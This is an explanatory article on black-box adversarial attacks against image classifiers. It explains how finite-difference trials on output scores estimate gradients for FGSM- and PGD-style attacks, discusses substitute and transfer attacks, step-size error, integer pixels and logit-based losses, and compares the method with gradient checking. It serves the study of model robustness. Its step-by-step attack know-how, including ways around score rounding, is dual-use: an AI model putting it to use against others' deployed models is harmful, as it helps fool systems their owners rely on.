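# Black-box attacks by trial perturbation: estimating gradients from a model's outputs

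## What can an attacker do who sees only a model's outputs?

A black-box attack by trial perturbation is a way to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer without seeing its internal workings. The attacker takes an input, such as a photograph, submits many slightly altered copies of it, and records how the model's scores change from copy to copy. The differences show which alterations push the model towards a mistake. This is numerical differentiation, which programmers also use to check the code that trains neural networks. The founding experiments date mostly from 2017 to 2019 and mainly concern image classifiers.

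Black-box attacks by trial perturbation adapt an older method, the white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's internals and can compute a gradient from them. An attacker who sees only the outputs can't compute the gradient, so they estimate it and otherwise follow nearly the same procedure.

### Scores, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes d numbers and returns a score for each of K classes. For a grey image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels on a side, d is 784 and K is 10. Inception-v3, a network that sorts colour photographs into 1,000 classes, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so its d is 268,203. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) writes the scores for an input x as F(x), where each score lies between 0 and 1 and the scores add up to 1. The network first computes an unrestricted number Z for each class, called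 a logit. It then applies the softmax function, which divides each class's exp(Z) by the sum of exp(Z) over all classes. The label is the class with the highest score.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a label of their choosing, and found such changes for every network they studied. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, and an attacker needs a way to find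 that direction.

The label alone gives an attacker little guidance, because it stays the same until an alteration is large enough to change it. The attacker needs an attack loss, a number that changes slightly with every small alteration. One common choice is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) sets it out in current notation. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox". The margin is 0.45. If an alteration changes the scores to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, the margin becomes −0.15, and the attack has succeeded because the margin is below zero. This is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, so the margin is the highest score among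 the other classes minus the score of the desired one. In both cases, the attacker tries to lower the margin.

Another choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the correct class's score. Training a network reduces this loss, while an untargeted attacker tries to increase it. In the cat example it rises from 0.36 to 0.92. Whether an attacker raises or lowers a loss depends only on how the loss is defined.

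A well-trained network often gives one class nearly all of the probability, leaving the other scores close to zero, so Chen and colleagues took logarithms of the scores before subtracting. The softmax denominator is the same for every class and cancels in the subtraction, so the difference between two log-scores equals the difference between the two logits. An attacker who receives the probabilities at full precision can therefore compute this loss as accurately as someone with access to the model's internals.

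The gradient of the attack loss with respect to the input is a list of d slopes, one per input value. A pixel's slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter and all the others stay fixed. To increase the loss, the attacker raises the values with positive slopes and lowers those with negative ones. Training also uses a gradient, but with respect to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, because it changes the weights rather than the images. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network, can compute both kinds. It works backwards from the output through every layer, so it needs the network's weights and structure.

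### Budgets, and two white-box attacks

An attacker who may change an image without limit can paste in a different picture, so attack papers set a perturbation budget, ε, and measure the change against it with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 each has an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white has size 1 in both. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore allows the first change and forbids the second, while an L2 budget of 1 does the reverse.

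The budget and the gradient together determine the simplest attack. For a small alteration, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all d values, of slope times change. Under an L-infinity budget each value may move by up to ε in either direction, whatever the others do. The best plan is then to spend the full allowance on every value and let the sign of its slope decide the direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

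Here y is the correct label, L is a loss that the attacker wants to raise, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input, and sign turns each positive component of the gradient into +1 and each negative one into −1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this method, called the fast gradient sign method. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives the targeted version, in which the plus becomes a minus and the target label replaces y.

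Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such a crude step works. If the slopes across d pixels have an average size of m, the step raises the loss by about ε·m·d. With ε at 0.1, m at 0.01 and 784 pixels, each pixel contributes 0.001, for a total of 0.78. The effect grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity size of the alteration stays the same. Random noise of the same size raises the loss by almost nothing, because its contributions cancel. The argument assumes that the loss is close to a straight line over the distance ε, which is only approximately true of real networks but evidently close enough for the attack to work. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, the method produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. An alteration of that size is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. On GoogLeNet, a network for colour photographs,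 the method changed the label of a picture with ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

The formula uses only the sign of each slope, not its size. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason why rough estimates can be enough for a black-box attacker.

One long step trusts the slopes at the starting point all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

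xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π stands for projection, which moves any point that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. With an L-infinity budget this only means clipping each value to within ε of where it began. For an L2 budget, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, write it, the attacker keeps the relative sizes of the slopes and scales the whole gradient to length 1 before taking the step. (The name says descent even though the formula climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

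An attack works better when it takes several small gradient steps instead of one large one. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the one-step method fooled ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 49.2% of test images. Ten steps of a tenth of the size, within the same budget of 16 out of 255 brightness levels, fooled it on 99.6%. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether a better use of gradients could find much more damaging alterations. They ran the attack on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, starting from 100,000 random points within the budget for each image. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone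 would do significantly better. The conjecture is unproven, but it helps to explain why black-box attackers chose to imitate this procedure.

### Three kinds of access

Every step in these formulas is simple arithmetic except the gradient. Whether an attacker can get the gradient depends on what access the model's owner provides.

| Access | What the attacker gets | What the attacker can compute |
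|---|---|---|
| Internals (white-box) | Weights and structure | The attack loss and its exact gradient, by backpropagation |
| Scores | A number for each class | The attack loss at any input submitted, but no gradient directly |
| Labels only | The name of the winning class | Whether a given input gets a different label |

An attacker who sees the model's scores can measure the loss at any chosen point with one query, but cannot directly observe its gradient. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can't measure the loss either. Nearly every small change to an image leaves the label unchanged, so label-only attacks need other methods and usually far more queries.

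Researchers disagree about how often outsiders can get a model's scores. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, held that attackers more often have labels than probabilities, and designed their attack for labels. Chen and colleagues replied that some phone apps and other software return confidence scores for any picture a user submits. Both were right about some products. Researchers also use the term "black-box" differently. Chen and colleagues reserve it for attackers who can query the model and call the case without queries "no-box", while Wang and colleagues call both cases black-box.

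### A home-made substitute, or the target itself

Before direct trials became practical, attackers who couldn't compute a target model's gradient mainly relied on training a substitute model whose gradient they could compute. They ran a white-box attack on the substitute and submitted the resulting images to the target, hoping to fool it too. This can work because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed this property, now called transferability.

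The attack by Papernot and colleagues needs only a few images to start, perhaps ten of each digit for a digit classifier. The attacker gets the target's labels for these images and trains a first substitute model on them. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to shift each image in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly, gets the target's labels for the new images, and retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. This cycle repeats several times. The choice of queries is essential, because substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn. Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on models that three companies hosted online, without knowing how those models worked inside. The MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the altered images, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%.

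Some later transfer attacks create adversarial examples without querying the target model. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker creates them using whatever models are available and sends the target only the finished examples.

An attack that fools one model may not transfer to another. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, but it fooled VGG-16, a network of the same broad family, on 36.5%, and ViT, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. Chen and colleagues, who had a rival method to promote, got the substitute approach to work on at most 40.6% of MNIST digits and found that it did not scale easily to a network as large as Inception-v3.

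Better transfer methods have since appeared. GRA, one of the stronger ones in the same benchmark, reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT. An attacker who can send the target few or no queries may have to use a substitute. With score access and plenty of queries, an attacker can instead estimate the target's gradient by querying it directly.

The attacker makes one pixel slightly brighter, submits the image and calculates the attack loss from the scores. Then the attacker makes the same pixel slightly darker than it was originally, submits the image again and compares the two losses. The higher loss shows which direction to change the pixel to increase the loss, and the size of the gap shows how much the pixel matters. The attacker then restores the pixel to its original value and repeats the trial with the next one.

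## How does raising and lowering one value reveal a gradient?

In a trial on one pixel, the attacker measures the loss twice, once with the pixel's value raised by a probe step, h, and once with it lowered by h. Dividing the difference between the two losses by 2h, the distance between the two inputs, gives an estimate of the pixel's slope. The estimate is rarely exact, because it is the slope of a straight line between two points on a curve, while the gradient consists of slopes at a single point. Its accuracy depends mainly on the size of h.

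### Forward and central differences

Let f(x) be the attack loss as a function of one input value x, with all the others fixed. If f is smooth, a Taylor series gives its value at a nearby point in terms of its derivatives at x:

f(x + h) = f(x) + h·f′(x) + (h²/2)·f″(x) + (h³/6)·f‴(x) + …

Here f′ is the slope that the attacker wants, f″ is the rate at which the slope changes, and f‴ is the rate at which f″ changes. Subtracting f(x) from both sides and dividing by h gives the forward difference:

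[f(x + h) − f(x)] / h = f′(x) + (h/2)·f″(x) + …

The terms after f′(x) are called truncation error because the formula cuts the series short. For small h, the largest term is proportional to h, so halving the probe step roughly halves the error.

The central difference also uses a lowered copy. Replacing h with −h in the series reverses the sign of every term with an odd power of h:

f(x − h) = f(x) − h·f′(x) + (h²/2)·f″(x) − (h³/6)·f‴(x) + …

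Subtracting this from the series for f(x + h) removes both f(x) and the f″ term. Dividing by 2h, the distance between the two copies, leaves

[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h = f′(x) + (h²/6)·f‴(x) + …

The error is now proportional to h², so halving the probe step cuts it to a quarter. Curvature bends the function away from its tangent by nearly the same amount on both sides of x, so its effect almost entirely cancels when the attacker subtracts one loss from the other.

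A central difference takes two queries per input value. A forward difference takes one query per value, plus a single query of the unchanged input that is reused for every value. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues chose central differences for their attack and used the estimates directly in the sign step in place of the true gradient.

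### A model with three inputs

A small model shows the whole procedure. It takes three numbers and returns the probability p of class 1:

p = sigmoid(2a − b + 0.5c)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. The model chooses class 1 when p is above 0.5. At the starting point, where a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.8, the sum in brackets is 1.2 and p is 0.7685. The attacker wants to push p below 0.5 but can't see the formula.

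With h = 0.1, the attacker raises a to 0.6 and gets a score of 0.802184, then lowers it to 0.4 and gets 0.731059. The difference is 0.071125, and dividing by 0.2 gives a slope of 0.3556. The attacker returns a to 0.5 and does the same with b and c.

| Value tested | Score when raised | Score when lowered | Estimated slope | Exact slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.802184 | 0.731059 | 0.3556 | 0.3558 |
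| b | 0.750260 | 0.785835 | −0.1779 | −0.1779 |
| c | 0.777300 | 0.759511 | 0.0889 | 0.0889 |

The exact slopes in the last column come from calculus, which needs the formula. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), or 0.1779 at this point, and multiplying it by 2, −1 and 0.5 gives the exact slopes. The estimates from six queries are within 0.0002 of these values.

A forward difference is less accurate. For a, it gives (0.802184 − 0.768525)/0.1, or 0.337, which is 0.019 too low, while the central difference is only 0.00016 too low. The forward error matches the Taylor series' leading error term, (h/2)f″, which is −0.019 here because f″ with respect to a is −0.382. Halving h to 0.05 halves the forward error to 0.0096 and cuts the central error to about a quarter, 0.00004.

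To lower p, the attacker moves each value against the sign of its slope. With an allowance of 0.35 per value, a goes down to 0.15, b goes up to 0.55 and c goes down to 0.45. The sum becomes −0.025 and p becomes 0.494, so the model predicts the other class. Ignoring the signs and lowering all three values by 0.35 would have left p at 0.663, too high to change the class.

Multiplying the size of each slope by 0.35 and adding the results gives a predicted fall of 0.218, to 0.551, which would not have changed the class. The actual fall was larger, 0.275, because the sigmoid gets steeper as p approaches 0.5. On a curve that flattened out, the same calculation would have overestimated the fall. Attacks that take many short steps avoid such a long extrapolation, but they have to repeat the trials at each new point.

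The forward differences are less accurate but have the same signs, so they would have led to the same altered input. An attacker who uses sign steps therefore needs an accurate slope mainly where the slope is close to zero.

### How small should the probe step be?

Making h too small makes the estimate less accurate, even though the Taylor series error shrinks with h, because a computer stores each number to a limited number of significant digits. Two scores from nearly identical inputs agree in most of their digits. Subtracting them cancels those digits and leaves largely rounding error, which dividing by h magnifies.

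MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Finite-Difference Approximations* demonstrate this by squaring a random 4 by 4 matrix and estimating the derivative with smaller and smaller forward steps. In 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps 15 to 16 digits, the relative error fell in proportion to the step until the step was about 10⁻⁸ of the matrix's size, then rose again. The notes' rule of thumb is to make the step about the square root of the relative rounding error, so that roughly half of the digits remain accurate after the subtraction.

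The best step for a central difference follows from adding up the two kinds of error. Let η be the largest error in any score that the attacker receives. At worst, one score is too high by η and the other too low by η, which shifts the estimated slope by 2η/2h, or η/h. Let M be a number that the third derivative doesn't exceed in size near x. The total error is then at most

M·h²/6 + η/h

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, prove this bound for a whole gradient, where both terms gain a factor of √d. The truncation term grows with h and the rounding term shrinks. Their sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to h, M·h/3 − η/h², equals zero:

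best h = (3η/M)^(1/3)

A forward difference with step size h estimates the derivative with an error of at most C·h/2 + 2η/h, where C is an upper bound on the size of the second derivative and η is an upper bound on the error in each model output. This error bound is smallest when h = 2√(η/C).

In the three-input model, M is about 0.1 for the value a. Suppose each score is correct to within 6 × 10⁻⁸, roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic. The best h is then about 0.012.

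| Probe step h | Truncation error | Largest rounding error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00017 | 0.0000006 | 0.00017 |
| 0.012 | 0.0000024 | 0.000005 | 0.0000074 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000002 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |
| 0.00001 | negligible | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.0000001 | negligible | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the possible error is larger than the slope, so even the sign is uncertain. A forward difference with its best step size, about 0.0008, could be off by 0.0003, around 40 times the smallest worst-case error for the central difference.

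A plot of the total error against h on logarithmic axes is V-shaped. In *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), Mikulski and Uhl measured this curve on a neural network by comparing central differences with exact derivatives at about a thousand points, using three number formats. The best step shifted between formats in line with the cube root in the formula. For BF16, a 16-bit format popular in deep learning, the best step was about 0.3, comparable to the whole range of the inputs, and they concluded that the format was unsuitable for finite differences. An attacker may well face the same problem if the target computes its scores in BF16. Rounding the scores or adding noise to them also increases η, and some defences rely on this.

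The formula is hard for an attacker to use because it requires M, which they don't know, and η, which they may not know. Mikulski and Uhl chose their steps by trying a range of candidates and comparing each estimate with the exact derivative, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) describes several ways to choose a step from function values alone. One compares the forward and central estimates to judge the size of the truncation error. Another reduces h until the gaps between successive central estimates begin to grow. Both require extra queries, but an attacker could try them on a few pixels and use the resulting step for the rest.

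Early attacks used a fixed step. Chen and colleagues used h = 0.0001 in all their experiments, on pixel values scaled to a narrow range around zero or one. Bhagoji and colleagues tried different steps on MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1. When they took differences of logits, steps from 0.01 down to 0.0001 gave roughly the same success rate, and smaller steps did worse. This hundredfold range suggests that an attacker seldom needs the formula's exact answer.

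Second derivatives are less forgiving. With the score of the unchanged input, the same two probes also give an estimate of f″:

[f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)] / h²

Chen and colleagues used this curvature estimate in one version of their attack to decide how far to move each pixel. For the value a in the small model, with h = 0.1, the estimate is −0.381, against an exact −0.382. But the formula divides by h², so rounding errors affect it far more than they affect the slope estimate. With h = 0.0001 and the 32-bit precision assumed above, they could shift the result by as much as 24. A step that works well for slopes can therefore be much too small for curvature.

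### Images that change in whole levels

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker can submit any number as an input, but most image files don't allow this. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that common formats such as PNG and JPG store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest change is therefore 1/255, or about 0.0039. A probe step of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of that, which is too small to store in such a file.

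The effect of such a probe depends on how the software converts it to a whole number. *DMS* (2024) lists rounding up, cutting off the decimals and rounding to the nearest whole number. Suppose a pixel starts at level 100 and the attacker tries 100.03 and 99.97. Rounding to the nearest level turns both into 100, so the scores are equal and the estimated slope is zero. Cutting off the decimals turns them into 100 and 99, so the scores differ by the effect of a whole level. An attacker who still divides by 0.0002 gets a slope with the right sign but about 20 times too large.

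The attacker can avoid this problem by probing in whole levels. This loses little accuracy if the scores are precise. In the three-input model, a step of 1/255 is close to the bottom of the V, with a total error of at most about 0.000016. Pixels at the ends of the range can only move one way. A completely black pixel, like most of those in an MNIST digit, can't go any lower, so the attacker has to use a forward difference there.

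Attacks designed for real-valued inputs can fail badly on ordinary image files. Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers*, tested several on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each attack had to raise the least likely class to a confidence of 0.9 and keep the image above 0.95 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. When pixel values were rounded to whole numbers, an attack based on finite differences for each pixel succeeded 99% of the time, about as often as a white-box attack. NES, which estimates gradients by changing all the pixels at once in random directions, succeeded on 8.7% of images.

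Gragnaniello and colleagues then allowed real-valued inputs, and NES succeeded every time. They attributed its earlier failures to rounding, which erased its small perturbations. But they had also removed the similarity limit, and the successful NES images had an average SSIM of only 0.88. Many of them would have failed under the original rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the rounding.

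Besides erasing probes, rounding can also spoil the finished adversarial example. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) distinguishes real adversarial examples, which fool the classifier as lists of decimals, from integer ones, which fool it as actual images. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), rounding rarely affects a sign step with ε at 0.1, about 25 levels, but an attacker who makes much smaller changes can't ignore it.

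An attacker can deal with both problems by rounding the working image after every update, so that each score is for an image that can be stored in a file. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for classifier robustness, found that this worked better for black-box attacks than rounding once at the end. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) reports that this rounding only slightly increased the number of queries its attack needed.

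The attacker doesn't need to know how the target rescales pixel values before passing them to the network, because multiplying a colour channel by a positive constant changes the sizes of its slopes but not their signs.

### Kinks

The Taylor series also assumes that f is smooth, and many networks aren't. One common reason is the ReLU, a component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has a kink at zero, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. At the kink, a forward difference gives 1, a backward difference (the output for the unchanged input minus the output for the lowered copy, divided by h) gives 0, and a central difference gives 0.5, which doesn't match the slope on either side.

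A kink near the starting point can also make the estimate wrong. A ReLU with an input of −0.03 has a true slope of zero. With h = 0.1, the raised input is 0.07, on the other side of the kink, so the forward difference is 0.7 and the central difference is 0.35. With any h below 0.03, both are zero, which is correct.

An attacker who has also queried the unchanged input can compare the forward and backward differences, which are 0.337 and 0.375 for the value a in the small model. On a smooth curve, the gap between them shrinks in proportion to h, so halving h to 0.05 would roughly halve the gap. If the starting point is exactly on a kink, the gap does not shrink to zero however small h becomes. The gap matters for a sign step only if the two slopes have opposite signs or one of them is zero.

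If the other layers of a ReLU network only multiply, add or take maxima, each logit is a straight-line function of the input until some unit switches on or off, so a probe that stays within one straight piece has no truncation error. This may help explain why a wide range of step sizes worked for Bhagoji and colleagues, whose MNIST networks all used ReLUs.

The margin can also add a kink, because a probe may change which of the other classes scores highest. Bhagoji and colleagues avoided this by choosing that class from the scores on the unchanged image and using it for both probes.

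### Which output to difference

A confident model makes the raw probability a poor thing to difference. Suppose that a second model multiplies the sum in the small example by 10:

p = sigmoid(10·(2a − b + 0.5c))

The model is no harder to fool than before, because the boundary between the classes is in the same place and the same step of 0.35 crosses it. But at the starting point p is now 0.999994. The sigmoid is nearly flat (saturated) there, and the slope for a has fallen from 0.356 to 0.00012. With h = 0.0001 and scores correct to within 6 × 10⁻⁸, rounding could change the estimate by 0.0006, five times the slope, so the attacker could easily get the sign wrong.

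Taking the logarithm of the winning score doesn't help, because the score is so close to 1 that its logarithm also barely changes. The useful information is in the losing class's score, 0.0000061. Small changes to the input multiply this score by a noticeable factor, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The attacker can therefore use the difference between the two log-scores, which equals the difference between the logits because the shared softmax denominator cancels.

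In the two-class example, log p − log(1 − p) equals 10·(2a − b + 0.5c). This is linear in each input, so a central difference has no truncation error at any h. It gives slopes of 20, −10 and 5. With h = 0.0001, the rounding error in each slope is about 0.001. For the original model, the slopes are exactly 2, −1 and 0.5, even with h = 0.1.

The model has to report the small score as a separate number with its own significant digits. An attacker who receives only 0.999994 in 32-bit form and subtracts it from 1 gets about two reliable digits. A service that reports four decimal places shows the losing class as 0.0000, which has no finite logarithm. But coarse rounding doesn't always stop the attack. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) argues that rounding a network's logits often makes differences in cross-entropy exactly zero but leaves the logit-based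 loss usable.

Bhagoji and colleagues compared the cross-entropy and logit losses. For an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, they differenced the correct class's probability and divided the result by that probability. For the logit loss, they differenced log-scores as described above. A single step of 0.3 fooled one MNIST network on 51.6% of images with cross-entropy and 92.9% with the logit loss. On a CIFAR-10 network, with a step of 8 levels, the rates were 49.1% and 86.0%.

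Saturation probably explains much of this gap. On MNIST, the cross-entropy attack changed its images only about half as much on average as the logit attack, although both could move every pixel by the same amount. That would happen if many of the estimated slopes were exactly zero, because the attack leaves a pixel unchanged when its estimated slope is zero. The cross-entropy attack also worked best on MNIST with a probe step of 1.0, the full range from black to white. A probe that large can shift even a saturated probability, but at least one of the two images made by raising and lowering a pixel by 1.0 is invalid. Rounding may not be the whole explanation, because the logit loss also did better, by 80.8% to 66.3%, when the attackers computed gradients by backpropagation on a different network and transferred the results.

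In single-step targeted attacks on the same MNIST network, the choice of loss made almost no difference (30.0% with cross-entropy and 29.9% with logits). This is probably because a targeted cross-entropy attack uses the logarithm of the desired class's score, which starts near 0 rather than near 1, and the logarithm isn't flat near 0. While the original class holds nearly all of the probability, that logarithm is almost exactly the desired class's logit minus the original class's, so the two losses measure nearly the same thing.

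## How is this related to gradient checking in backpropagation?

A gradient check tests backpropagation code using the same trials as the attack. The programmer compares each estimated slope with the one the code computed, whereas an attacker has no computed slope.

### The chain rule run backwards

Backpropagation treats a network as a chain of simple operations. In the forward pass, the computer carries them out one after another, from input to output. The earlier three-input model, p = sigmoid(2a − b + 0.5c), multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and applies the sigmoid. At the same starting point, a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.8, p is 0.7685.

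The backward pass starts at the output and works towards the inputs. At each operation, the computer applies the chain rule from calculus by multiplying the slope arriving from the later operations by the slope of the operation itself. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026), a set of Stanford course slides, calls these slopes the upstream gradient and the local gradient.

In the small model, the sigmoid's local slope is p(1 − p), or 0.1779. The addition passes this slope unchanged to all three products. In each product, the slope for one factor is 0.1779 times the other factor, so the slope for the input a is 0.1779 × 2 and the slope for its weight is 0.1779 × 0.5.

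| Product | Slope for the input | Slope for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × a | 0.3558 | 0.0889 |
| −1 × b | −0.1779 | 0.0356 |
| 0.5 × c | 0.0889 | 0.1423 |

A single backward pass gives all six slopes, both those for training and those for a white-box attack.

Larger networks need only a few more rules. A ReLU passes the arriving slope on if its input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. Where one number feeds several later operations, the computer adds the slopes that come back from those operations. Each operation needs only its own local slope and the arriving slope, so the same software can handle any network built from operations it has rules for.

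It is easy to make a mistake when writing those rules. A network with a faulty backward pass may still train, but badly, so the mistake can go unnoticed. In *Regularization and Optimization*, a lecture from the same Stanford course, Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2026) describe the gradient from calculus as exact and fast but error-prone, and the numerical gradient as approximate and slow but easy to write. They advise students to train with the calculus gradient and check it against the numerical one.

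### A check, step by step

Suppose a programmer wants to check the slope for the small model's first weight, which is 2. The backward pass gives a slope of 0.088947. With everything else unchanged, raising the weight to 2.001 gives a score of 0.768614, and lowering it to 1.999 gives 0.768436. The difference between the unrounded scores, divided by 0.002, is 0.088947, which matches the backpropagated slope to six decimal places.

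To judge the agreement, the programmer computes a relative error:

relative error = |numerical − backpropagated| / max(|numerical|, |backpropagated|)

The relative error here is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. If the programmer had left the factor (1 − p) out of the sigmoid's derivative, the backward pass would have returned 0.384 and the relative error would have been 0.77.

The programmer divides the difference between the two slopes by the larger slope, because the size of the gap matters only relative to the slopes. A gap of 0.0001 hardly matters if both slopes are near 1, but it is a serious error if they are near 0.00001. If both slopes are exactly zero, the formula divides by zero, and the programmer counts the result as a pass.

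Real bugs tend to produce large errors. In the matrix-squaring example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a small change δA in a matrix A changes the square by AδA + δA·A. A student might write 2AδA, which is wrong because the order of multiplication matters for matrices. With a perturbation around 10⁻⁸ of the matrix's size, the correct formula had a relative error of about 10⁻⁸, while the wrong one had an error of about 1, large enough for even a crude finite difference to expose.

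A common rule of thumb is that a relative error above 0.01 usually means a bug, and one between 0.01 and 0.0001 is suspicious. An error of 0.0001 is acceptable if the network has kinks but too high if it is smooth, and 10⁻⁷ or less is good. Larger errors are acceptable in deep networks because errors build up from layer to layer.

PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, applies a fixed rule in its function *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck*. The default probe step is 10⁻⁶. A slope passes if the gap between the code's value and the estimate is no more than an absolute tolerance of 0.00001 plus a relative tolerance of a thousandth of the slope. The absolute tolerance prevents false alarms over tiny slopes, but it can also hide mistakes. For example, if the true slope is 0.000005 and the code returns zero, the check passes.

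The assignment *CS 6384 Computer Vision Homework 4* is much stricter and requires every difference to be below 10⁻⁹. For a function whose values and third derivative are around 1, the smallest worst-case error of central differences is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ in 64-bit arithmetic and 2 × 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic. A correct program can therefore meet the limit in 64-bit arithmetic but would probably fail in 32-bit.

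### Why correct code can fail, and faulty code can pass

The most common mistake is to run the check in single precision, the 32-bit format that many networks use. With PyTorch's default step of 10⁻⁶, a rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ in each score can shift the estimated slope by 0.06, about 60 times the tolerance for a slope of 1. PyTorch warns that the check will probably fail at this precision. Programmers usually switch to 64-bit numbers for the test and switch back for training.

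Kinks in the loss cause false alarms too, because a central difference across a kink mixes two slopes, while backpropagation uses only one. A programmer can record which ReLUs are on in each probe and discard any trial in which a ReLU turns on or off between probes. Checking with only two or three training examples also helps, because the loss then has fewer kinks.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network on every run. If the programmer leaves it on, the raised and lowered copies pass through different networks. If this alone changes the loss by 0.01 and h = 0.0001, dividing by 2h produces an error of 50 in the slope. The programmer can turn dropout off or give both runs the same random seed so they switch off the same parts. An attacker whose target adds random noise to its scores faces a similar problem but can't control the seed.

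Faulty code can pass the check for other reasons. Many training losses include a penalty on large weights, and if the penalty is much bigger than the rest of the loss, its correct gradient can hide an error in the gradient of the rest. Programmers avoid this by first checking the loss without the penalty. They also run the check after a little training, because a new network's weights can be so small that a faulty backward pass gives nearly the right gradient.

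A gradient check also can't find errors in the forward pass. *CS 6384 Computer Vision Homework 4* warns students that the check tests only whether their backward pass matches the forward pass they wrote. If the forward pass computes the wrong function and the backward pass differentiates it correctly, the check still passes.

For an attacker, the same limitation is an advantage. The trials measure the slopes of whatever the target actually computes, including any bugs.

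### What changes when an attacker runs the trials

| | Gradient check | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Values moved | Usually the network's weights | The input's values, such as pixels |
| How many | A sample is often enough | All d, in a full round of trials |
| Answer to compare with | The backpropagated slope | None |
| Precision | Usually 64-bit | Whatever the service returns |
| What has to be right | The slope, to several digits | Often only its sign |
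| When | A few times during development | At each new point in the attack |

The difference between weights and inputs matters least, because a loss depends on both and the central difference works the same way for either. PyTorch's gradient-checking function can check gradients with respect to an image's pixels as well as a layer's weights. Researchers studying defences also compare numerical gradients with backpropagated ones to look for gradient masking.

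The number of slopes matters far more. A programmer can check a few slopes from each part of the network and assume the rest are correct, because one rule usually computes thousands of slopes and a mistake in it affects many of them. The sample should cover every part separately, because a layer has far fewer biases (the constants it adds to its sums) than weights, and a purely random sample could easily miss them.

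In a very small network, a programmer can check every slope. The interactive guide *MicroGPT Visualized* computes all 2,480 slopes of a tiny language model on a single name, "yuheng", both numerically and by backpropagation, and compares the results. If the code is right, the two gradients should differ by about 10⁻⁷ or less. After the check, the guide uses only backpropagation.

According to PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), the default check moves the inputs one at a time, while a fast mode moves them all at once along a random direction. For a function with one output, the central difference then gives the slope along that direction, which the software compares with the dot product of the backpropagated gradient and the direction. The central difference takes only two forward passes, however many inputs there are.

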